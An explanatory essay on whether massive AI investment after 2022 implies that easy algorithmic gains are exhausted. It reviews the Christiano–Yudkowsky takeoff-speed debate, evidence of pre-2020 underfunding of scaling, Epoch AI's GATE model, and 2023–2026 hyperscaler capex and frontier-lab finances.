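# The scale of AI investment after 2022 and what it implies about remaining easy gains

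## Why should the amount of money in AI matter for sudden jumps?

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) has grown from a few billion dollars a year in research spending before 2020 to about a trillion dollars a year in 2026. Most of this money now comes from a few technology companies and pays for computer chips and the data centers that house them. A smaller part pays for research, meaning the people, experiments and computing used to find better methods.

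The growth in spending bears on a dispute about whether AI will advance gradually or in jumps. Some researchers expect each system to be somewhat better than the one before. Others expect at least one jump, a sudden advance equal to many years of earlier progress. Gradual progress would give governments and safety researchers time to study weaker systems before much stronger ones exist, while a jump would not. People who expect gradual progress often argue on economic grounds that a field with a great deal of money in it has already found the easy and obvious improvements, so the rest will come in small steps.

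Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly chips, servers and data centers. Research effort is the total input to AI research, measured in dollars, people, computing or some mix of them. The two overlap only in part. A company that buys a billion dollars of chips to answer customers' questions adds a billion dollars to capex but very little to research effort. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which researchers measure by how much less computing they need for the same performance. If a result that took a thousand chips last year takes five hundred of the same chips this year, the methods have become twice as efficient. An easy gain is an improvement that is large compared with the research effort needed to find and test it.

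### The argument from spending

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), set out the gradual view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing advocate of the sudden view, criticized the essay in an online chat. Christiano joined him that evening, and they continued the debate the following week. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains the dispute in plain language.

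Money came into the discussion because Yudkowsky kept citing cases of sudden progress, especially AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. Christiano answered that few people had been working on Go.

The first premise is that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. Researchers tend to try the cheap and promising ideas first, so the remaining ideas cost more or return less. Alexander mentions research showing a similar pattern across science, where the number of researchers has grown exponentially while the rate of discovery has stayed roughly constant. Christiano adds that big jumps tend to occur in areas where few people work, and that these areas attract few people mostly because their results are not very important.

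Christiano's second premise is that AI will attract enormous spending before it becomes transformative, meaning that it changes the world economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He expected useful but imperfect systems to come first, and investors to spend more once they saw what those systems earned. He imagined investment rising until it was limited by the supply of skilled people rather than money. He put spending on the relevant technologies at perhaps $1 billion a year. About ten minutes later in the same chat, he put AI research and development at more like $10 billion a year, with a further $100 billion or so for research on computer hardware, and guessed that the eventual figure would be in the trillions.

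The two figures for AI differ by a factor of ten, and Christiano did not reconcile them. He may have meant "relevant technologies" to be narrower than AI research as a whole. The gap hardly matters for his purposes, since a rise into the trillions is at least a hundredfold from either figure. How the trillions would be spent matters more, because Christiano counted hardware research and the construction of new computing clusters along with AI research proper. Only money spent looking for improvements can use up the easy ones, so a trillion dollars of capital spending does not by itself make the second premise true in the sense the argument requires.

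Christiano concluded from these premises that late advances will be small relative to the field. Suppose that AI methods become more efficient by a fixed factor each time cumulative research effort doubles. A project that spends $1 billion in a field that has already spent $1 billion doubles the total, so it makes methods more efficient by that full factor. The same project in a field that has already spent $1 trillion adds a tenth of a percent to the total, roughly one seven-hundredth of a doubling. Christiano did not offer this formula, but he did say, about Go programs, that a forecast depends on how performance varies with research spending, and that most reasonable forms of that relation would give roughly the right answer.

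The formula assumes a smooth relation between effort and results, which Yudkowsky doubted. Christiano expected one because AI companies aim directly at usefulness. Alexander illustrates the point with a company that improves its products for years but has never opened a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. This jump is possible only because management ignored an obvious way to make money, and a competitive industry with trillions of dollars at stake should have few such oversights.

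Christiano also thought that the record of AI since the early 2010s looked this way. His example was the transformer, the network design behind modern language models and perhaps the best-known new idea of that decade. He guessed that the LSTM, the older design it replaced, would trail it by a factor of about three on language modeling if researchers kept making routine fixes to the LSTM. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-2. If his guess is right, even the gain from the transformer was small compared with the growth in model size that money paid for.

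Christiano said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the field went from $100 billion of research spending in its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. A large budget that suddenly arrives in a little-explored field can itself produce a jump, so the pace of the increase matters as well as the level. Christiano also didn't think the argument was conclusive. In a later comment, he gave about a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, by which he meant world output doubling within one year without first having doubled over four years.

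### Could investors miss the decisive idea?

Yudkowsky accepted that some rich industries improve smoothly. He agreed that in chipmaking it is hard for anyone to make transistors 50 percent better than those of TSMC, the leading manufacturer. But he objected to treating this as the normal case. Money goes where people already expect a return, and an idea may be badly priced until someone shows that it works.

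His favorite example was the Wright brothers' airplane. By 1903 people had spent a great deal on machines for travel, but almost none of it on what the brothers were doing. He thought technologies often advance where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". A trillion dollars could be spent on what looks like AI research, and the decisive system could still be an odd prototype that received little of the money.

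Yudkowsky argued that Christiano's conclusion holds only if AI has no important secrets left by the time it becomes powerful. He used "secret" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of a fact that people could know but few yet do. Without such secrets, no one could spend $1 billion on computing for the key approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky could imagine such a world, and granted that the first path to human-level AI might come from work at the center of the investment boom, but he refused to assume it.

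Yudkowsky drew a parallel with stock markets, which have far more participants than AI research and much lower barriers to entry. Shares connected with Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property developer, were falling sharply at the time, though he had read about the company's troubles several weeks before. He asked why anyone should expect investors in AI to be early if traders can be this late with public information. Christiano noted that the market as a whole had dropped only about 1.5 percent over those few days. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the larger swings around Evergrande itself. The episode proves little either way, but it shows how much of the disagreement is about the quality of investors' judgment, which can't be inferred from the amount they invest.

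Yudkowsky also had a doubt about the second premise. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky was mildly skeptical that AI would ever attract trillions, because he expected regulation to keep many AI products off the market. The spending of 2026 has largely removed this doubt, but the doubt about direction remains.

Christiano replied that new ideas almost always begin as poor products. The Wrights' airplane had to become much better before it affected how people traveled, and by then aviation was an industry with many firms and a lot of money. He thought AI had already had its equivalent of the first flight, in the early successes of deep learning (training large, many-layered neural networks), and was now in the industrial phase.

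The atomic bomb is the hardest case for this reply, and Christiano treated it as the outer limit of what he found plausible. He pointed out that it came from a country with about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, and that the Manhattan Project took only a couple of percent of total munitions spending. The advance came from the biggest spender, which supports his argument. But a small share of the spending in a very rich field, put into an unusual approach, produced the field's largest advance, which supports Yudkowsky's argument at least as well.

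### Where does a field end?

A reader of the exchange raised a different problem, which is that whether a field is crowded depends on how the field is defined. Very few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers took it up, but a fair number were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Similarly, a successful startup may have been the only company working on its problem, even though software is one of the busiest industries. After any jump, a defender of the theory can say that the winning technique was a small, uncrowded field of its own. If defenders can always say this, no jump could count against the theory.

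Christiano answered by defining a field by its goal instead of its technique. When a goal is obviously valuable, many people pursue it in every way they can see, and in fields of this kind most progress has been gradual by most measures. He mentioned solar panels, rockets and semiconductors as fields where the same question arises. The question is then how often a neglected technique suddenly overtakes the best existing one at something people care about, which can be as broad as making money. He thought this happens but accounts for a minority of progress. For well-studied problems in algorithms, he guessed that about 10 percent of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from big jumps and the rest from steady refinement.

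He also expected warning before a jump, because a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one, and in an important field people invest heavily in it well before it catches up. Observers can therefore track both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. He made an exception for a private project that puts in, say, 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, since outsiders would then see a jump even though insiders had seen steady progress.

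This answer removes the circularity, but jumps can still be important because some new technologies have much larger effects than others. If one advance in ten is a jump, its importance depends on which advance it is. Someone with money in horse breeding in the late 1800s could have said, correctly, that new technologies rarely displace established ones, and still have been ruined by the automobile.

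Christiano argues that progress in a crowded field is smooth because many people are searching, so they find the large gains early. The reader who raised the boundary problem also suggested that cause and effect might run the other way as well, and this objection may be more damaging than the first. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements will attract many workers, because people of ordinary ability can make progress there and get paid for it, while a field whose remaining advances are few, large and difficult will attract only a handful. If so, the number of people working in AI is evidence about the kind of progress it offers today, but only weak evidence about what comes after.

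Another participant suggested considering two quantities: the natural lumpiness of the discoveries remaining in a field and the total effort that goes into finding them. For any given lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother. But if the lumps are large enough, even tens of trillions of dollars will leave some jumps. The likelihood of sudden jumps therefore depends both on the amount of money and on facts about AI methods that spending figures don't reveal.

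A third contributor proposed checking examples like the Wright brothers by counting the failures too. If startups as a class returned 100 percent while the rest of the economy returned 5, investors would plainly be missing something. If startups returned 10 percent with the failures included, the extra return would look like ordinary compensation for risk. Similarly, cheap ideas in AI research would have to return more on average than mainstream work, failures included, to show that money is in the wrong place. One cheap idea that paid off enormously is little evidence of this.

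### Saturation and misallocation

Two hypotheses come out of this dispute. The first, saturation, is that existing researchers have already taken the easy gains open to them. A new kind of researcher, such as an AI system, might still find gains that people had missed. The second, misallocation, is that total spending is high but some promising lines of research get too little of it. The usual explanation is that too much goes to scaling, the practice of improving models by using more computing, data and parameters with broadly the same methods. If nearly all the money goes to scaling, the field can be very rich and still leave cheap ideas elsewhere untested.

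Both hypotheses could be true of different parts of the field, since scaling could be saturated while other approaches remain neglected. Christiano's conclusion requires every approach that might matter to be saturated, while Yudkowsky's requires only one neglected approach with a large gain in it.

A smooth record of past progress is consistent with both hypotheses. Alexander quotes the writer Gwern, who describes progress as a stack of S-shaped curves. Each approach improves slowly, then fast, then levels off, and the overall trend continues only if somebody finds the next approach in time. A leveling-off in scaling would also fit both hypotheses. The evidence that could distinguish them is mostly outside the main line of work, in what researchers with small budgets still find there and whether their good results attract funding.

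| Evidence | If saturation holds | If misallocation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Extra research effort buys less and less algorithmic progress, whichever approach it goes to | Returns fall in the approach with most of the money and stay high in poorer ones |
| Cheap discoveries | Rare, and small in effect | Frequent enough to notice, large in effect, and often from small teams |
| Funding of other approaches | Alternatives have had serious money and returned little | Alternatives get a small share, even after promising results |

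## Was AI research underfunded before 2020?

A field is underfunded when investors stop spending while another dollar would still return more than it costs. Whether this was true of AI before 2020 depends on whose return counts, since a discovery can be worth a lot to the world but little to the company that paid for it. It also depends on what people knew at the time. An investor in 2018 did not know that large language models would become valuable products, so a choice that looks foolish now may have been reasonable.

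The answer affects how much to trust Christiano's argument about crowded fields. If large companies passed over a cheap and valuable improvement when AI research already cost billions of dollars a year, then a fairly well-funded field doesn't reliably find its easy gains.

### Training costs and budgets

AlexNet, the image classifier that began the current era of deep learning, ran on consumer hardware. It won a 2012 contest in which its five best guesses were all wrong for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described training it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Each card cost about $500 at launch, according to Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

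Five years later, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which its developers trained on one machine with eight GPUs. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) calculated what training that model and GPT-2 would cost at cloud rental prices. A widely quoted estimate for GPT-3 comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, which Li wrote for a company that rents out GPUs. The estimate assumed the lowest cloud price on the market.

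| System | Hardware and time for one training run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 2 consumer GPUs for five to six days | About $1,000 to buy both cards |
| Transformer, larger version (2017) | 8 GPUs for three and a half days | $289 to $981 |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 32 of Google's own AI chips for a week | $12,902 to $43,008 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | The equivalent of one GPU for 355 years | $4.6 million |

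Estimates of training costs are rough. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) puts the cost for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, at between $80,000 and $1.6 million.

A research project also needs many training runs. Strubell and her colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over about six months in the logs for one of their own language models. The computing would have cost $103,000 to $350,000 in the cloud, about 2,000 times as much as training the model once. If the transformer needed the same multiple, the computing to develop it cost between $600,000 and $2 million.

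The multiple is much smaller for very large models because nobody can afford thousands of attempts. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assume that developing such a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as its final training run. They put the hardware cost of GPT-3's whole development at about $4 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total cost for the four models they studied in detail, so GPT-3 probably cost $6 million to $9 million including salaries. The hardware estimate covers only the value the chips lost while the project used them. Buying the chips outright costs 10 to 100 times as much, so GPT-3 was cheap only for an organization that already had a large cluster or could rent one.

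Several companies had enough money to train GPT-3 before 2020. Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, ended 2019 with about $120 billion in cash and marketable securities, roughly 26,000 times Li's estimate of GPT-3's training cost. DeepMind's accounts show spending of about £570 million in 2018 and £720 million in 2019, so the GPT-3 run would have taken around half a percent of a year's budget. OpenAI was far smaller. Its tax filing for 2017 shows expenses of a little under $30 million, including about $8 million for cloud computing.

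DeepMind had already used a comparable amount of computing in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go program. GPT-3 took only twice as much, by OpenAI's estimates, which Branwen reproduces. So DeepMind, the best-funded laboratory, could have built something like GPT-3 without a larger budget, but chose to spend its money on other research.

### Why richer laboratories held back

In an essay written in the months after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen asked why Google had not built it first. He concluded that the limiting factor was "less hardware than human". In his view, Google Brain, then one of Google's two main AI laboratories, cared too much about products to pay for such a speculative experiment. He thought DeepMind, the other laboratory, expected general intelligence to need many separate algorithms, which researchers would have to invent, partly by studying the brain. DeepMind would spend heavily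 on scaling up a method that already worked on a hard problem, but he thought it did not believe that scaling up a plain text predictor would produce new abilities.

OpenAI did believe this, and it had less to lose. It could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so betting on scale made sense even if the odds were poor. Branwen called the belief a secret, in much the same sense in which Yudkowsky used the word, although OpenAI published its evidence and most other researchers weren't persuaded.

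Branwen was guessing at rival laboratories' motives from outside, and his prediction of what they would do next was too pessimistic. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he noted that no other laboratory had produced a model with more than 17 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's 175 billion, and he thought an arms race unlikely. The skeptical laboratories did respond to the evidence after a year or two. Meta trained a copy of GPT-3, and Google trained a model three times as large. In 2025 Branwen added a note to his essay saying that GPT-3 had, roughly, started the race after all.

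Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, also thought that the field had been slow. In a 2021 chat, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said that over the previous decade it had failed to scale up neural networks quickly to the point where money limited their size. He was answering Yudkowsky's complaint that economic forecasts leave out the disasters and follies of real history. Shulman replied that past growth figures already contain "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", and gave the slow scaling as one example.

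Shulman mostly agreed with Christiano about the pace of progress. He thought AI software had improved fairly steadily on measurable tasks, without ten years of gains arriving in one. He accepted that companies had underinvested in scaling but still expected smooth progress, reasoning that past trends already include such mistakes. Underfunding makes a jump possible, but a field can also use up a neglected opportunity gradually as budgets grow.

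### Was the AI industry an efficient market?

Some participants in the debate over sudden progress drew the stronger conclusion that the AI industry was not an efficient market, meaning one in which investors have already taken every profit that the available information reveals. World labor compensation is about $50 trillion a year, so a company that captured even 1 percent of it would earn $500 billion a year. Branwen thought that models with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. If such a model, built with the methods of 2020 and modestly more computing, could have done much of the work that people do for pay, then any of several companies could have bought an enormous income for a trivial sum, and none did.

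The argument is valid, but its first premise looks too strong. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for developing GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $90 million, more than 20 times as much as for GPT-3. GPT-4 was useful, but it could not do most paid work, and developers have since spent far more. A weaker version of the argument still holds. OpenAI spent less than $10 million on an advance that other large laboratories then paid to copy and could have made first.

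Even the weaker version shows inefficiency only if the information available at the time gave investors good reason to expect a profit. Christiano can also reply that his argument concerns a later stage, after useful products have attracted far more money. That is fair, but then the years before 2020 can't serve as evidence that AI companies take their easy gains promptly.

### Benefits that leak to others

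The standard economic explanation for why sensible companies spend too little on research is that they capture only part of its benefits. The private return to a project is the profit of the company that pays for it, while the social return also includes the benefits to everyone else, such as customers and competitors. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $30 million to the world, but the company can capture only $6 million of that. The company is right to turn it down, and the world forgoes a net gain of $20 million. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that the social returns to research by American firms were at least twice the private returns.

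Before 2020, AI research often benefited organizations that had not paid for it. Krizhevsky and colleagues released the code that let them train AlexNet on GPUs. "Attention Is All You Need" described the transformer and linked to code for it. Google had paid for much of that work, and its competitor OpenAI used the design to build its GPT models, the basis of its main product.

Leakage explains the slow start of scaling less well. OpenAI could keep GPT-3's parameters secret and charge for access, but it could not hide that a model of that size worked. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible, because scientists who know that a problem has an answer are already halfway to finding it. Whoever paid for the first large test of scaling would give the result to everyone, so each laboratory had some reason to wait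 for another to go first. But OpenAI paid for the test, even though a company as large as Google could have earned more from the result. Different beliefs about scaling explain this better than leakage does.

Competition can also, in principle, lead to too much research rather than too little. A company that develops a slightly better product may take customers from its rivals, and that part of its profit is no gain to society. We therefore need measurements to know whether the private return to research is higher or lower than the social return.

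### The GATE model

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has estimated how much the world should invest in AI using *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these increase "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, which raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

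Research has diminishing returns in the model. If S is the efficiency of AI software and I is yearly spending on software research, then

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ sets how much harder progress becomes as methods improve, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to spending. Hardware research follows the same form, with a default λ of 0.14, so doubling yearly spending speeds up progress by only about 10 percent.

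Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, estimate that the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. For comparison, they cite the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. Their figure is so high because investment in the model brings forward the automation of all labor, and doing so even slightly is worth a great deal.

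Several assumptions produce this result:

- A single planner makes every investment decision, aiming to maximize the consumption of a typical household over time, with future well-being discounted at 5 percent a year.
- The planner knows in advance how much computing each level of automation will take.
- AI can eventually do every task, given enough effective compute, and needs no robots or other special equipment to do so.
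- Training data never runs short, and competition between companies plays no part.

Users can relax some of the model's assumptions. One option, the "R&D wedge", makes research look less productive to the planner than it is, to reflect the fact that companies capture only part of its benefits. With a wedge of 10, Potlogea and Ho found that optimal investment in 2025 barely changed, probably because most of the money in the model buys computing, not research. They then also had the planner assume a 50 percent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. With both changes, optimal investment fell from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent.

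Potlogea and Ho admit they can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and suggest that investors may see flaws in the model. When Epoch AI announced GATE, it called the model's immediate allocation of a fifth of world output to AI unrealistic and advised readers to treat the results as qualitative. GATE is also a weak guide to the years before 2020, because its simulations start in 2025 and very few investors in 2018 would have given a 50% chance that all labor would be automated.

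The logic behind GATE does apply to earlier years, though, and a rough calculation suggests that even a small chance of speeding up automation would have justified more spending. A week of world labor compensation is worth about $1 trillion. Ignoring discounting, society should have been willing to spend $1 billion for a 1-in-1,000 chance of bringing full automation forward by a week. If full automation was 20 years away, discounting at 5 percent a year raises the required chance to about 3 in 1,000. On this view, AI research was almost certainly underfunded from society's standpoint. But the calculation counts all of labor's pay as a gain and leaves out any harm from AI, including harm from its arriving sooner, so people who doubt that faster progress is good have no reason to accept it.

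### What investors could have known

Some evidence for scaling was available early. In 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they expected better results simply from waiting for faster GPUs and larger datasets. In a small test of this, their two-GPU network had a five-guess error rate 1.2 percentage points lower than a network half as wide on one GPU. The Chinese company Baidu published a study of scaling in 2017, and in January 2020 OpenAI researchers showed that the prediction errors of language models fell along smooth curves as models, data and computing grew.

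Those curves described how well a model predicts text, and nobody knew how to tell from them how useful a model would be. Branwen, one of the strongest advocates of scaling, had thought the curves were starting to bend and that further growth might be hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters. He knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted what GPT-3 achieved. Informed people remained doubtful even after GPT-3. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* argued that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. It was therefore not obvious in 2018 that an executive should fund such a project.

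Chips and software were an obstacle in the early 2010s. AlexNet's designers had to split their network across two cards because each had only three gigabytes of memory, and they had to write their own code to train it fast enough. In the trend that Cottier and colleagues use, a dollar buys about 38 percent more computing each year. On that trend, GPT-3's $4.6 million training run would have cost about $60 million in 2012, before the transformer existed, and about $12 million in 2017. The 2017 figure is probably a little low, since the trend leaves out one-time gains from less precise arithmetic, but Google could easily have afforded several times as much. Falling prices also gave companies a legitimate reason to wait.

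Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that the cost of final training runs roughly tripled each year between 2009 and 2022. For the largest models, Cottier and colleagues found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016. At the slower rate, costs rise tenfold in a little over two and a half years. If developers had been willing to spend ten times as much on each run, the field would have been ahead by about that long, so the lower spending caused a meaningful delay, but not one of decades.

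Investors had also seen many expensive failures, and anyone who cites GPT-3 as a missed opportunity has to count these too. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent roughly $400 million on AI computers in the 1980s and early 1990s and had little commercial effect. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a medical adviser based on IBM's Watson before shelving it. In 2021 Shulman noted that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, still did not seem to have matched the accident rates of human drivers. Small bets failed too. Strubell and her colleagues describe an automated search for better network designs that cost at least $150,000 at standard cloud prices and improved a translation score by only 0.1 points.

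The failures only partly excuse companies for not testing scaling, because a test was so cheap. A company could have run 20 experiments the size of GPT-3 for less than $200 million, about a quarter of DeepMind's spending in 2018. If 19 had failed, the one success would have had to be worth $200 million to cover the cost, which is not much for a general advance in software. This is a good case that companies underinvested in scaling between 2017 and 2020, even by the standards of the time. It is much weaker evidence about other lines of AI research, where nobody knows what the unfunded experiments would have found.

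## How much money has gone into AI since ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, in November 2022. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2026, the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers, will have spent about $1.6 trillion on capital expenditure (capex). At their 2022 rate, they would have spent about $950 billion less. That difference is a rough estimate of the extra spending due to the AI boom.

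Christiano guessed that AI investment would eventually reach the trillions, and spending on chips and buildings nearly has. But his argument also depends on how suddenly the money came and what it bought, and dollar totals can mislead on both. Some of the money paid for ordinary cloud services or for components that had become more expensive, and some of the largest published sums are promises to spend in later years.

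### Capital spending by year

The asset manager Vanguard has published annual spending totals that start in 2020 and end with analysts' consensus forecasts. It does not list the companies included, but its totals are close to the combined spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet. Vanguard's figure for 2025 is $416 billion, while those four companies spent $410 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*.

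TrendForce, a market research firm, tracks spending by nine companies: the same four plus Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Its latest figures appear in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The table's 2025 figure is calculated from TrendForce's estimate that spending will rise 106 percent in 2026.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex, Vanguard | Change on the year before | Nine companies, TrendForce |
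|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | about $465 billion |
| 2026 (partly forecast) | $777 billion | +87% | $957 billion |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1.1 trillion | about +40% | over $1.5 trillion |

The companies' own results make the 2026 figures believable. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $79 billion, Alphabet $51 billion and Meta $35 billion, which leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft. Together they spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, and their full-year forecasts add up to $720 billion to $740 billion. To reach that, they need to spend $205 billion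 to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the third.

Vanguard's total for 2026 is still 5 to 8 percent above those forecasts, a gap that different definitions of capex could explain. Amazon's forecast of $220 billion covers only cash payments, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases, which let a company use equipment now and pay for it over several years. The data firm FactSet's estimate of nearly $800 billion, reported in EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), includes both finance leases and customer prepayments. The totals may also omit some construction. Meta is paying for only a fifth of two data center projects expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent the finished buildings. Growth rates are therefore meaningful only within a single series.

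The companies have given no totals for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four companies together, and TrendForce has raised its growth forecast for the nine from 50 to 60 percent. The analyst forecasts behind Vanguard's series then level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since the four companies' plans for 2026 totaled about $640 billion in January and had risen by roughly $90 billion by October.

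The series also gives a first indication of how suddenly spending rose. Christiano thought sudden progress more likely if a field spent ten times its past total in a single year. Capex has not risen that sharply, since the 2026 total is only about two-thirds of what the same companies spent over the previous six years. AI spending has grown more abruptly. If it includes everything above the 2022 level, it rose from nothing in 2023 to $82 billion in 2024, $257 billion in 2025 and $618 billion in 2026. On this crude measure, the companies spent nearly twice as much on AI in 2026 as in the earlier years of the boom combined. That is still far from Christiano's tenfold jump, and it measures spending on construction, while he was talking about research.

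### Money raised by AI developers

Frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, have also raised large sums. The best documented case is Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. Financing brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, including a $65 billion round in late May. But the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to 93 percent of all it had raised. Fundraising totals are therefore a poor measure of research effort up to now, and a better guide to what a lab will be able to buy over the next few years.

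Anthropic's computing bill is a better guide to what it has used. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the bill at $433 million for 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Customers pay for much of this. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter.

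Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on November 17, set out a plan to sell 825 million shares on the stock market at $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion in total. The company would sell about 801 million of those shares, and existing shareholders would sell the rest. On these terms the company would receive $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, which would bring the total it has raised to about $200 billion.

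OpenAI has published less. It raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. According to PitchBook, it filed for its own public offering on June 8, and investors now expect the sale in 2027. It has disclosed the electrical power of its computers, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing grew faster than its power, about 17-fold over those two years, because newer chips do more with the same power.

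### Why commitments are not spending

The largest numbers in the news are usually commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing in the future. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus put its commitments at $518 billion in September (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). The October filing gave roughly $800 billion, and an amended version one week later gave $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The last figure includes contracts that Anthropic signed after the end of September.

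These contracts cover about two decades, so their $895.4 billion total averages about $45 billion a year, only slightly more than Anthropic was already paying for computing in the third quarter. The payments won't be even, since about $161 billion of the total consists of five-year leases on Google's AI chips, but the average shows how much a long contract can inflate a headline figure. Some of the money may not be spent. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70 percent of seven contracts worth $630 billion, measured by value, were non-cancellable.

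Adding commitments to capex also counts the same machines more than once. Anthropic rents nearly all of its computing, so its own capex was only $482 million in the first half of the year, but it has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud business. To supply such customers, Google's parent company, Alphabet, buys chips and puts up buildings, which appear in its capex. At the end of September, Alphabet itself had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. Adding Anthropic's contracts, Alphabet's contracts and Alphabet's capex may therefore count a single chip three times. Using capex alone avoids most of this problem.

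### Ordinary business and higher prices

Hyperscalers still have to build for the large businesses they had before ChatGPT. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in third-quarter capex, and the rest went to other businesses, such as retail. The cloud division also serves many customers who want ordinary storage and computing. Demand for these services is rising too, partly because of AI. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) notes that customers who run AI systems in the cloud also buy more of the other cloud services.

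The chipmaker Nvidia's accounts give a rough idea of how AI's share of capex has changed. Its revenue from computing products for data centers, as compiled by Epoch AI, was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2022, $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in the one after. Those figures equal 7, 25 and 42 percent of Vanguard's capex totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The percentages aren't true shares, because Nvidia has other customers and the hyperscalers also use chips from other designers, but the upward trend is clear. In 2023 total capex fell slightly while Nvidia's computing revenue more than tripled, probably because the hyperscalers moved money within their existing budgets. AI spending is therefore smaller than total capex in any one year, but it has grown faster.

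Higher prices, by contrast, inflate the growth figures. Microsoft's chief financial officer attributed $25 billion of the company's capex budget to the rising cost of memory chips. That is 13 percent of the $190 billion planned for 2026 in Techzine's *Quarterly results*, or 15 percent of the $170 billion to which Microsoft had cut the plan by October. If price increases took the same share of every hyperscaler's budget, Vanguard's total would have grown by about 60 percent in 2026 without them, instead of 87 percent. This is only an illustration, since Microsoft may be unusual and its $25 billion may not cover exactly one year of price increases.

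Other evidence suggests that memory has become a larger expense. The fast memory attached to AI chips now makes up 63 percent of the cost of their components, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Part of this rise may reflect more memory on each chip rather than higher prices. But Samsung, one of the main suppliers, has reported a record margin of 72 percent, which would be hard to explain without a shortage.

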